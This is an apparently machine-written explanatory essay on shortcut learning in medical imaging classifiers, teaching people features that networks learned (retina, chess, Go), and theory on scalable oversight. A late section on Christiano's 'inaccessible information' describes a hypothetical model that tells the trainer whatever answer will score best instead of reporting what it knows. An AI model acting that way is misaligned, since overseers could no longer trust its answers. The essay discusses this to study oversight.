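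In this invented example, a ninth of the image would give an AUC of only 0.68. The real networks lost almost no performance, so each region of an X-ray must largely repeat the same information. This suggests a cue that affects the entire image, such as the patient's build or the way the hospital exposed and processed the X-ray. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) similarly cites earlier work in which a classifier could identify race from the number of pixels at each grey level, without their positions. Average brightness is not enough, since Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of 0.50 from averages.

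### Partial explanations

Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site could still predict race. They concluded that the networks did not depend on local differences in how hospitals image patients of different races. That conclusion now looks too strong, because one machine can produce quite different pictures depending on the exposure, the field of view and the patient's position. Hospitals usually X-ray standing patients from behind and bedridden patients from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If patients of one race are more often bedridden when X-rayed, the view is a clue to race.

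Lotter (2024) investigated such settings and found, according to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, that technical parameters, including the view, contribute a great deal to the recognition of race. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that compares two sets of radiology images and describes the differences in words. After applying it to X-rays of White and Asian patients, its developers attributed the networks' success largely to non-biological factors. But a correct description of how two sets differ doesn't show that a network uses the difference. To establish that, someone still has to remove the difference and test the network again.

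The clearest evidence about where a racial signal lies comes from heart MRI scans. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish Black from White volunteers in scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. All the scans came from one scanner model at one centre, and each of the 218 Black volunteers had a White counterpart of the same sex and about the same age. Accuracy was 96% with the complete image and 91% with the heart blurred out. Cropping the image tightly around the heart reduced accuracy to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

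Heat maps were strongest over the heart in only 6% of the test images. In 42% they were strongest over other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, and in 50% over image artefacts. Some artefacts are faint repeated copies of the skin and fat, so it is hard to separate the effects of the body from those of the imaging technique. The Black volunteers also had a slightly higher average body-mass index, 28.6 compared with 26.9.

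A network's failure on the cropped image doesn't prove that the heart contains no clue, because a different network might succeed. A network that received only hand-drawn outlines of the heart chambers, with no image, was right 74% of the time. The outlines show where the heart lies in the frame, which the crop removes, but they also show its shape, which the crop keeps.

None of these studies has reproduced the chest X-ray result from cues that people can name. A complete explanation would list measurable cues that, on their own, let a simple model reach an AUC close to 0.97. People have recovered part of what the networks learned, but nobody can say how large a part until someone produces such a list.

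### Shortcuts in diagnosis

A cue such as the X-ray view would be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason the user cares about. Shortcuts are easier to demonstrate in diagnosis because doctors know what a disease should look like.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals.

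A classifier could get much of that score by recognizing which hospital an image came from. In the combined test images, roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. A classifier that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would place a random pneumonia case above a random image without pneumonia about 73% of the time. Another 25% of such pairs come from the same hospital and count as ties, worth half each. The AUC is then about 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

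The pneumonia network could easily have learned to do this. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was wrong about only 14 of 30,450 images from Mount Sinai and NIH. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital without the markers. When the pneumonia network was tested on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital didn't help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. In Indiana it was 0.815.

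To confirm the cause, the team built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each of the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is consistent with the network using the hospital to predict the disease.

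Several early COVID-19 studies repeated the mistake in an extreme form. They trained networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network, which lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The same problem occurred when they trained on positive and negative images from a single Spanish region.

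They then swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. In one pair, the new marker raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Unlike the race audits, this test altered a specific cue that people could see and measured how much a trained network depended on it.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed that a successful prediction can mean little. They trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. (*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a later critique of how people talk about AI, describes the accuracy as moderate.) Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Presumably diet varies with where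 people live and how old they are, while X-rays vary with the clinic, the machine and the patient's age. The association may be real, but it does not show that beans affect the knee.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Anyone who looks for a metal marker can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied patterns that people can't see at all. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f turn an image x into a number. The feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] > 0, which means that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ from a set of permitted small changes:

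E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. The sum of the 10,000 pixels in the invented example above is a non-robust feature. It separates the groups with an AUC of 0.92, but an opponent can make a typical image from the brighter group score like one from the darker group by darkening every pixel by 0.02 standard deviations, a change no person would notice.

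Researchers already knew that tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, could make a network classify a dog as a cat, and many considered this merely a defect. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs in this way and labeled each one with the network's new answer, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone. Nearly all the labels were wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about cats and dogs that also holds for photographs neither network has seen.

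A non-robust feature may depend on the animal itself rather than on the camera or the background, so it is not necessarily a shortcut. No one knows whether the race classifiers use such features. But the experiment shows that a network can classify new images correctly using features that mean nothing to people.

### From recognising race to missing disease

If a diagnostic network can recognise a patient's race, it might use race as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* highlights a harmful kind of error, in which a network classifies a sick patient as healthy and the patient goes untreated. On 666 X-rays, Yang, Liu and colleagues found that CheXzero was about as accurate as radiologists for several conditions, but how often it missed disease varied much more between patient groups.

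Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on one Boston hospital's X-rays to detect three conditions and the label "no finding". They then trained probes to predict age, race or sex from each network's internal features. Networks whose features better predicted a patient's group also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For example, the correlation was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age and "no finding".

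The researchers could shrink the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. One method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and penalises the first network whenever the prediction is correct. But a network that was fair in Boston was often unfair elsewhere. Fairness in Boston was negatively correlated with fairness at other hospitals in five of 16 combinations of condition and patient group, and only weakly correlated in three more. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the group led to fairer results at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

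As Yang, Zhang and colleagues note, such correlations don't establish that the networks used race to make their diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen review evidence against that possibility: networks trained for a single disease revealed about as much about race as a network trained only on everyday photographs, which suggests that learning the disease added little information about race. They also report that differences between racial groups in how often disease is missed tend to disappear after accounting for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

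Their own experiment suggests the link is even weaker. They trained a disease classifier with several precautions, including using only frontal views and varying the images during training, which *Drop the shortcuts* had found to improve fairness. Race could be predicted from the classifier's features with an AUC of only 0.64. The 0.97 in the earlier study came from networks trained specifically to recognise race, so it measures what an image contains, not what a diagnostic network uses.

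On X-rays from another hospital, cropping to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced the AUC further, to 0.57, but made diagnosis worse. Although race was harder to predict from the blacked-out images, the difference in diagnostic performance between racial groups was about 0.08, the same as with unaltered images, while cropping reduced it to 0.07.

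Even a proven dependence on a patient's group would not always be a fault. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a classifier that didn't use it would be worse. An auditor can measure whether a classifier depends on sex, but deciding whether it should requires medical knowledge.

### What an overseer could notice

The usual check on a classifier is to test it on images left out of its training. If these come from the same hospitals as the training images, they contain the same shortcuts, so a network can pass by recognising the hospital instead of pneumonia. Tests at other hospitals are better, but some shortcuts work there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that looks for the tube will succeed at every hospital that treats the condition, but it will fail on patients who haven't been treated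 yet, who most need a diagnosis. Regulators don't always require tests at other hospitals. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration leaves the assessment to the developer. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that the agency had approved 671 AI devices for radiology by May 2024.

A radiologist who checks the network's verdicts can catch wrong ones, but agreement does not show why the network was right. Amplification, which breaks the question into parts, has the same weakness, because a person would ask about the signs a radiologist looks for in pneumonia, such as whether and where the lungs look cloudy. They would ask which hospital the image came from only if they already suspected that it mattered. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's images had inverted colours in the archive, so that air appeared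 white. Anyone could see this, but Zech and colleagues noticed it only after their network had separated the departments perfectly and they had gone back to look at the images.

Once people suspect a particular shortcut, they can test for it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one named cue. In tests on four collections of COVID-19 X-rays, sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in the one that computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. *RoentMod* uses a generative model to add one disease to a normal X-ray, then checks whether a classifier also raises its estimate for other diseases, which it often does. Both methods require someone to choose what to look for, and the second also assumes that the generative model changes nothing else in the X-ray.

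DeGrave and colleagues looked for shortcuts without having to list candidates in advance. They trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into ones that resembled the positive collection, and the reverse, then compared each image with its altered version. The model made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also repeatedly added or removed markers and changed the brightness at the edges. The researchers could then test these cues, and exchanging the markers confirmed that the network relied on them. An overseer could use a model in the same way to find possible shortcuts that no person would have suspected. The method works only for cues that people can recognise once they are pointed out, so it would not help with a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in every pixel, because the two images would look identical.

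## Teaching experiments: can people learn what the machine learned?

An audit can show which part of an image a classifier depends on. A teaching experiment goes further by testing whether people can do the task once they are taught what researchers have found. If they can, the skill is one that humans can learn.

How people learned also matters. They can learn from a stated rule, which others can follow and criticise. Or they can study examples with the right answers until they start answering correctly, as the network did, and end up with a skill they cannot explain. Only learning from a stated rule counts as deliberation, and most of the experiments so far have mixed the two methods or relied on examples alone.

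### Measuring the retina

Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million retinal images to recognise a patient's sex, which it did with an AUC of 0.97. According to Delavari and colleagues, the network's heat maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. People can learn from these maps where to look, but not what differs between men and women.

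Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, ignored the network and began with features that eye doctors already knew how to measure. They photographed one eye of each of 112 healthy young volunteers and recorded the shape of the optic disc, the angles of the main vessels and the colour at eight places around the disc. Redness, calculated as R/(R + G + B) from the average red, green and blue brightness, averaged 0.52 in men and 0.49 in women on the side of the disc nearest the temple. They suggested that this is because men tend to have a thinner choroid, the layer behind the retina, so its large blood vessels show through more. A weighted sum of seven such measurements distinguished the sexes with a score of 77.9%.

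The paper calls this score an accuracy rate, but it is an AUC of 0.779. The two measures can differ widely. Of the volunteers, 76 were men, so a formula that always answered "man" would have been 68% accurate with an AUC of 0.5. Korot and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on the same images. Suppose men and women are equally common and their scores follow two bell curves of the same width, d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), and the best possible accuracy is Φ(d/2). Under these assumptions, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, and one of 0.779 to about 71%.

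More data helped the formula only a little. In *Sex determination using color fundus parameters in older adults* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023), the same group took 42 measurements from each of 1,653 eyes and reached an AUC of 0.804. The volunteers were older, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the formula needs more features rather than better weights. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) concede that their measurements may not fully capture the differences between the sexes. They also report that the method works less well in young children and improves around puberty. Sex hormones may therefore cause some of the differences, an idea the group would not have got from a network that only outputs "male" or "female".

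### Teaching the retina

Yamashita and colleagues could not tell whether the network used the features they had measured. Delavari and colleagues therefore took their ideas from a network, which they trained on a few thousand images. They then used a program to alter photographs so that the network would classify them more confidently as male or as female. Only the "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. The researchers used heat maps and these pictures to write 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.

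They tested all 14 on 100 new images, and nine held up. When they tested those nine on 400 more images, five held up again. Compared with women, men have a darker ring around the optic disc, a vessel network with more branching points, more branches and a greater total length, and more vessel coverage in the upper part of the retina on the temple side. The optic disc had seemed clearly larger in men in the first set of images, but in the second the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

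Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of eyes, one male and one female, and picked the male one in each pair. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the novices 52.0%, and neither score was distinguishable from guessing. Everyone then spent about 15 minutes watching a presentation of the new features and practising on 50 pairs, learning the right answer after each. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

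The share of such pairs that someone judges correctly is by definition comparable to an AUC, so people had covered about a third of the distance from guessing to 0.97. However, the network they learned from was far weaker than the best ones. Its AUC was 0.66 on one set of images and 0.73 on another, so people did nearly as well as it did. Delavari and colleagues take this as consistent with people having learned everything they could from the network. But a person and a network can have the same score and be right about different eyes. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a network that reaches 0.97, from which people might learn more.

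It is also unclear how much the stated rules contributed. The verified differences are small. Men's vessels had 349 branching points on average and women's 333, but individuals of the same sex typically differ from the average by more than 50. Someone who counted the points perfectly and always chose the eye with more of them would be right only about 58% of the time. A perfect observer who combined all five features would score about 65% even if the features were independent, which they can't be, since a vessel network with more branches also has more branching points. People judging by eye scored slightly higher than 65%. Perhaps the test pairs differed more clearly than the 400 images did, or perhaps the practice trials taught people something the presentation had not stated. A third group, given the practice without the presentation, would have helped settle this.

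Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) described an earlier, similar attempt in a letter replying to Yamashita and colleagues. They trained a network that was 82.9% accurate and covered parts of the images with grey squares to see which parts mattered. Ophthalmologists had offered many guesses about what such networks detect, including traces of mascara. One serious guess was based on the fact that one X chromosome is randomly switched off in each of a woman's cells, which might leave a pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 such patients as female, and the team dropped the idea. After looking through hundreds of images, they settled on the angle between two veins.

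They then put a quiz online that included a tutorial on features such as this angle, 50 practice images with feedback, and 50 test images. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%. Pooling their answers raised this only to 58%, presumably partly because people who follow the same rule make the same mistakes. The best participants scored around 70%, but this could be luck. If all 210 had an underlying accuracy of 54%, the top scorer on a 50-image test would be expected to get a little over 70%. The images that people classified confidently and correctly also did not tend to be the ones the network classified with high confidence.

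| | AUC, or share of pairs judged correctly | Accuracy on single images |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on 1.8 million images | 0.97 | |
| Network built without writing code | 0.93 | 86.5% |
| Network in the quiz study | | 82.9% |
| Formula using measured features | 0.78–0.80 | |
| Small network used to find features to teach | 0.66–0.73 | |
| Ophthalmologists after 15 minutes of teaching | 0.66 | |
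| Quiz-takers after the tutorial and practice | | 54% |

The formula does better than the people, although it fits on one page. It uses exact colour measurements from software, while the people had to estimate colour by eye. So people deliberating with measuring tools can work out part of what the classifier learned. Nobody has found the rest, and none of these experiments shows whether it can be described briefly.

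### Chick sexing

Delavari and colleagues compare their result with an older one about chickens. Hatcheries separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, and the task had a reputation for taking years to master. The psychologists Irving Biederman and Maggie Shiffrar reported in 1987 that much of the task depends on the shape of one small structure, which bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. After brief instruction on where to look and what to look for, novices' accuracy on a set of 18 photographs rose from about 60% to 84%. Professional sexers did no better than the trained novices on the same photographs.

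The novices had learned the rule, but they were too slow to replace the professionals, who sort about a thousand live chicks an hour with very few errors. Still, the result suggests that a skill can have an explanation even when the people who have it can't give one. Delavari and colleagues write that the main difficulty may lie in finding the crucial feature, which beginners can use once somebody points it out.

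It is unclear how far this carries over to networks. One visible feature accounted for most of the difference between the chicks in the photographs, whereas the best single retinal feature that Delavari and colleagues verified would, as calculated above, get 58% of pairs right. If a skill depends on hundreds of such weak cues, people could be taught each one and still be unable to hold them all in mind.

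### Michie's criterion and a perfect table

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in 1988 that we should judge a learning program partly by what people can learn from it. His weak criterion requires only that the program predict better as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols that people can read. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people well enough that they do better than people who studied the same data without its help.

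Neither retinal experiment included that last comparison, but Stephen Muggleton and colleagues did in a 2018 study of a program that writes its conclusions as short logical definitions. People failed to learn the concept from examples alone but could apply it correctly when given the program's definition. So people can easily understand some ideas that they struggle to find. However, the program could only learn rules that had a short definition, and it is unclear whether what a neural network learns has one.

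Michie and the Slovenian computer scientist Ivan Bratko studied a harder case, the chess ending in which a king and two bishops face a king and a knight. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a complete table of its positions. He worked backwards one move at a time from positions where the game is decided, marking each position with its result and the number of moves needed. Chess authorities had believed for more than a century that the side with the knight could often hold a draw. The table showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take as many as 66 moves.

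John Roycroft, a leading authority on chess endings, tried to learn the ending by studying the table's play, but he did not master it. Although the table was computed rather than learned, his attempt separates the barriers unusually well. Roycroft had all the data, the computer had done all the computation, and every piece was visible on the board, but he lacked a description shorter than a table with many millions of entries.

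One expert's failure doesn't prove that no such description exists. In 2009 Bratko and other researchers in Ljubljana used a similar table to produce written instructions for winning a different ending, in which a king, bishop and knight play against a lone king. A chess expert supplied reasons wherever the program's explanation was wrong, and the chess teachers who reviewed the instructions considered them suitable for pupils. But players had long known how to win that ending, so the concepts already existed, whereas somebody would have had to invent them for two bishops against a knight.

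### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried to find ideas that people did not have. Probes for known concepts can't find such ideas, so the researchers looked for what distinguishes the plans AlphaZero chooses from those it rejects.

When AlphaZero searches, it chooses one line of play and rejects others. Each position in these lines produces a pattern of activity in the network, a long list of numbers z. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that makes v·z higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They treated each v they found as a candidate concept. To avoid elementary ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move.

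The researchers filtered the candidate concepts, first by testing whether another program could learn them. For each one, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between grandmasters. In one late layer, the patterns from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000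 original candidates.

A concept that passes the second filter is unusual in human games, but some player may still have thought of it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of the concepts resemble familiar ideas, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage, applied where a human player would not think to use them.

### Four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part. A 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A puzzle counted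 as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version gives the last result as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Altogether, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

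Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. With that larger error, the gain is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence against luck is much weaker than the reported error implies.

A larger problem is that the study had no control group. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was wrong, a player may simply start looking for unnatural ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that elite players search for surprising moves anyway. That is plausible, but the study could have tested it with a second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did make this comparison with their artificial students, and those trained on a concept's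 positions improved considerably more than those trained on random ones. There is no such evidence that the human players learned the particular concepts.

Agreeing with AlphaZero also doesn't always mean playing better. In one puzzle it chose a move that led to an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that several other moves also drew but gave the opponent chances to go wrong, so AlphaZero's was the worst of them in practice. Those chances made no difference to AlphaZero's choice, because it assumes an opponent as strong as itself. The scoring could also be too harsh. Players in the final phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a failure. Nobody measured whether the four players played stronger chess afterwards.

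The result shows that people can probably learn some of what AlphaZero learned, but the filtering means it provides little evidence of how much. The researchers had discarded every concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, along with any that a simple weighted sum cannot express. A program's ability to learn a concept may not be a good guide to a person's, either. On the other hand, the players had only a few examples and limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest that they might have learned more if they could have tried their own moves against AlphaZero and seen its replies.

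### What the grandmasters could put into words

Nobody told the players what the concepts were, because nobody knew. They learned entirely from examples, and what they took from them varied.

In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster moved it directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to attack a knight, which tempts Black to drive the bishop away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens the defences of Black's king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn has advanced but lost if it hasn't. Once the grandmaster had seen the line, they could explain why provoking the pawn was clever. That explanation is a piece of deliberation that another player can check on a board.

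In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn from in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the solutions to both puzzles exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes while improving White's pieces, but they admit that this may not capture the idea. The description would also fit much ordinary good chess. So people could explain why each move was good, but the concept that supposedly linked the moves remained a list of weights. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, apparently without a rule to apply.

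Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first phase and understood the general plan, but in the last phase rejected the right move because Black could reply by holding on to extra material. Chess players learn early to count material and keep the king safe, and these principles may make exceptions harder to spot.

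### Go since AlphaGo

Professional Go players have in effect been part of a much longer version of this experiment since 2016, when AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. They now train daily with programs such as KataGo, which is free and can analyze any position. According to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the program's move more than 37% of the time.

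In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of decisions rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared, and that players also tried more new moves. As in the chess study, a program scored the moves, so players who memorise the openings it rates highly will score well without understanding them. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that Lee likens the difference in strength between him and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth, and credits it to learning from AI.

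Results against the programs are harder to explain by memorisation. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo. He lost the first and won the next two, the last by eleven and a half points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). He had a two-stone handicap in his favour, which Lantz, in *go lives*, describes as roughly one extra move at the start. So the best human player still needs help, but not much. Without earlier matches on the same terms, we can't say how much of his result he owes to studying the programs.

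The professionals seem to have learned mostly intuition. Michelle Kim (2026), in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, quotes one of them as saying that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling". Even the best players do not understand all of the programs' moves, and Kim reports that they have not yet worked out general principles behind them. This is better evidence than the results of a 15-minute slide presentation, because the professionals are highly motivated and have studied full-time for ten years. It suggests that much of the programs' skill has no description short enough for players to find easily. But players study to win, so they have little reason to look for a theory if intuition is enough.

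An amplification scheme could still use such a player. If H has absorbed some of KataGo's judgement, H can answer questions about Go that no professional could have answered in 2015, and the model will learn from those answers. But H could not give the other people in the tree reasons for the answers. Unless they played the game out, they would have to rely on H's track record, as they would with the program itself.

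## Theory: putting learned knowledge into a form people can judge

A Go player who has absorbed KataGo's judgement can test it by playing out the game, but an overseer has to make many judgements that can't be tested this way. In 2020 Christiano argued that training a model on answers people can check may do little to make its other answers truthful. His example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say. People can train it by comparing its predictions with her words. To predict them well, the model probably has to represent something about her thoughts, but nobody has a record of her thoughts to train it on. Christiano called this kind of knowledge inaccessible information.

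### Answers that look right

By his definition, information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers would also supply it. For example, a model that has learned to forecast the next day might also forecast the next month correctly. A description of Alice's thoughts is probably inaccessible. A model may need to represent her thoughts to predict her words, but it doesn't need the extra machinery to turn that representation into a description people can read.

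Suppose we try to add that machinery with more training. We ask whether Alice is happy in her job and reward answers that are plausible and fit with everything she says. A model could earn the reward by translating its representation of Alice into words. It could also earn it by predicting which answer the trainer will like best and giving that one. This might take less new machinery, since a model that can predict Alice can probably predict the trainer too. If L(x, y) is the penalty the trainer gives answer y to question x, this second policy always outputs the y with the lowest L, so no honest answer can score better, and an honest answer that looks wrong will score worse.

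Christiano worried less about scientific theories than about intuitions, because theories are usually simple enough to state. Someone who senses that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another, may have no justification except that such hunches have been right before. To show the harm of ignoring this kind of knowledge, he imagined a company that makes every decision by running experiments on things it can easily measure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill, and its code would become impossible to maintain. The company would lose to its rivals, and people who rely only on accessible information might similarly lose to AI systems that use everything they have learned.

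Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because a trained model would eventually have knowledge that the tree of people never produces. That makes inaccessible information an obstruction in the sense he used in his 2016 essay.

### Searching for a text

About a month later he was more optimistic, because he had thought of a scheme he called learning the prior. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Imitative generalisation searches for a text, Z, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data, whereas ordinary training searches for weights that fit the data.

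Let D be a set of examples, each with an input x and a known label y. We want labels for a new set, D*, which may differ from D in important ways. The search looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over all the examples in D. Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives to Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the same person gives to label y for input x, taking everything in Z as true. The procedure has four steps:

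1. People compare pairs of texts and choose the more plausible one. They also judge how likely a label is if a given text is true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search uses these models to look for the text with the highest total.
3. When the search reaches texts unlike those people have judged, people judge some of the new ones, and the models train again.
4. People use the winning text to label a random sample of D*. A final model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

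By Bayes' rule, the winning text is the one a person would consider most probable after studying all of D, although nobody has to study more than one example at a time. The networks only imitate human judgements on inputs like those they trained on, and people decide how what was learned from the old data applies to the new data.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes imagines labellers who know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds. Every husky in D is standing on snow, while some in D* are on grass. An ordinary network might learn to label a photograph as a husky when many pixels in its lower half are white. This rule works perfectly on the huskies in D but fails on those in D* that are on grass.

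Suppose D contains 1,000 photographs of huskies. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another describes it as whatever appears on a white background. If people using either text give the correct label a probability of 0.95 for every photograph, both texts score 1,000 × ln 0.95 ≈ −51.3 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and a difference of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.) The choice then depends on how plausible people find each text. If they consider the wolf-like description a thousand times more plausible, its total score is higher by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so it is chosen. People who use it will recognise a husky on grass.

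Now suppose a third text gives a very odd rule, and people using it give each correct label a probability of 0.99. Its score is 1,000 × ln 0.99 ≈ −10.1 nats, about 41 nats better than the others. It therefore wins unless people find it less plausible by a factor of more than e⁴¹, or roughly 10¹⁸. Each photograph adds only 0.041 nats to its advantage, but 335 photographs are enough to offset people's judgment that a rule is a million times less plausible.

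The scheme can therefore accept true rules that seem strange. Before 2017 an ophthalmologist might have thought it very unlikely that any rule could identify a patient's sex from the retina, but enough labelled photographs would have outweighed that judgment. Unfortunately, enough data would also outweigh doubts about a strange rule that merely happens to hold in D. If the white background gave 0.99 and the wolf-like dog gave 0.95, the scheme would probably choose the white background.

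A written shortcut is still easier to handle than one hidden in a network's weights. In the pneumonia study, a text might have included the statement that most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. That was true and believable, so it could have received a high score. But a person who read it would know that it didn't help diagnose a patient in Indiana.

The formula also penalizes detail. Each arbitrary yes-or-no choice in a text should halve its plausibility, a penalty of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so a gain of 41 nats offsets about 60 such choices. A vaguer text has a smaller penalty, and Christiano intended Z to express uncertainty where there is some. Suppose a person thinks that each case of a new disease could infect from 0 to 10 others, with every value equally likely. The penalty is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for a text that puts the figure between 2 and 3, and twice that for one that puts it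 between 2.4 and 2.5.

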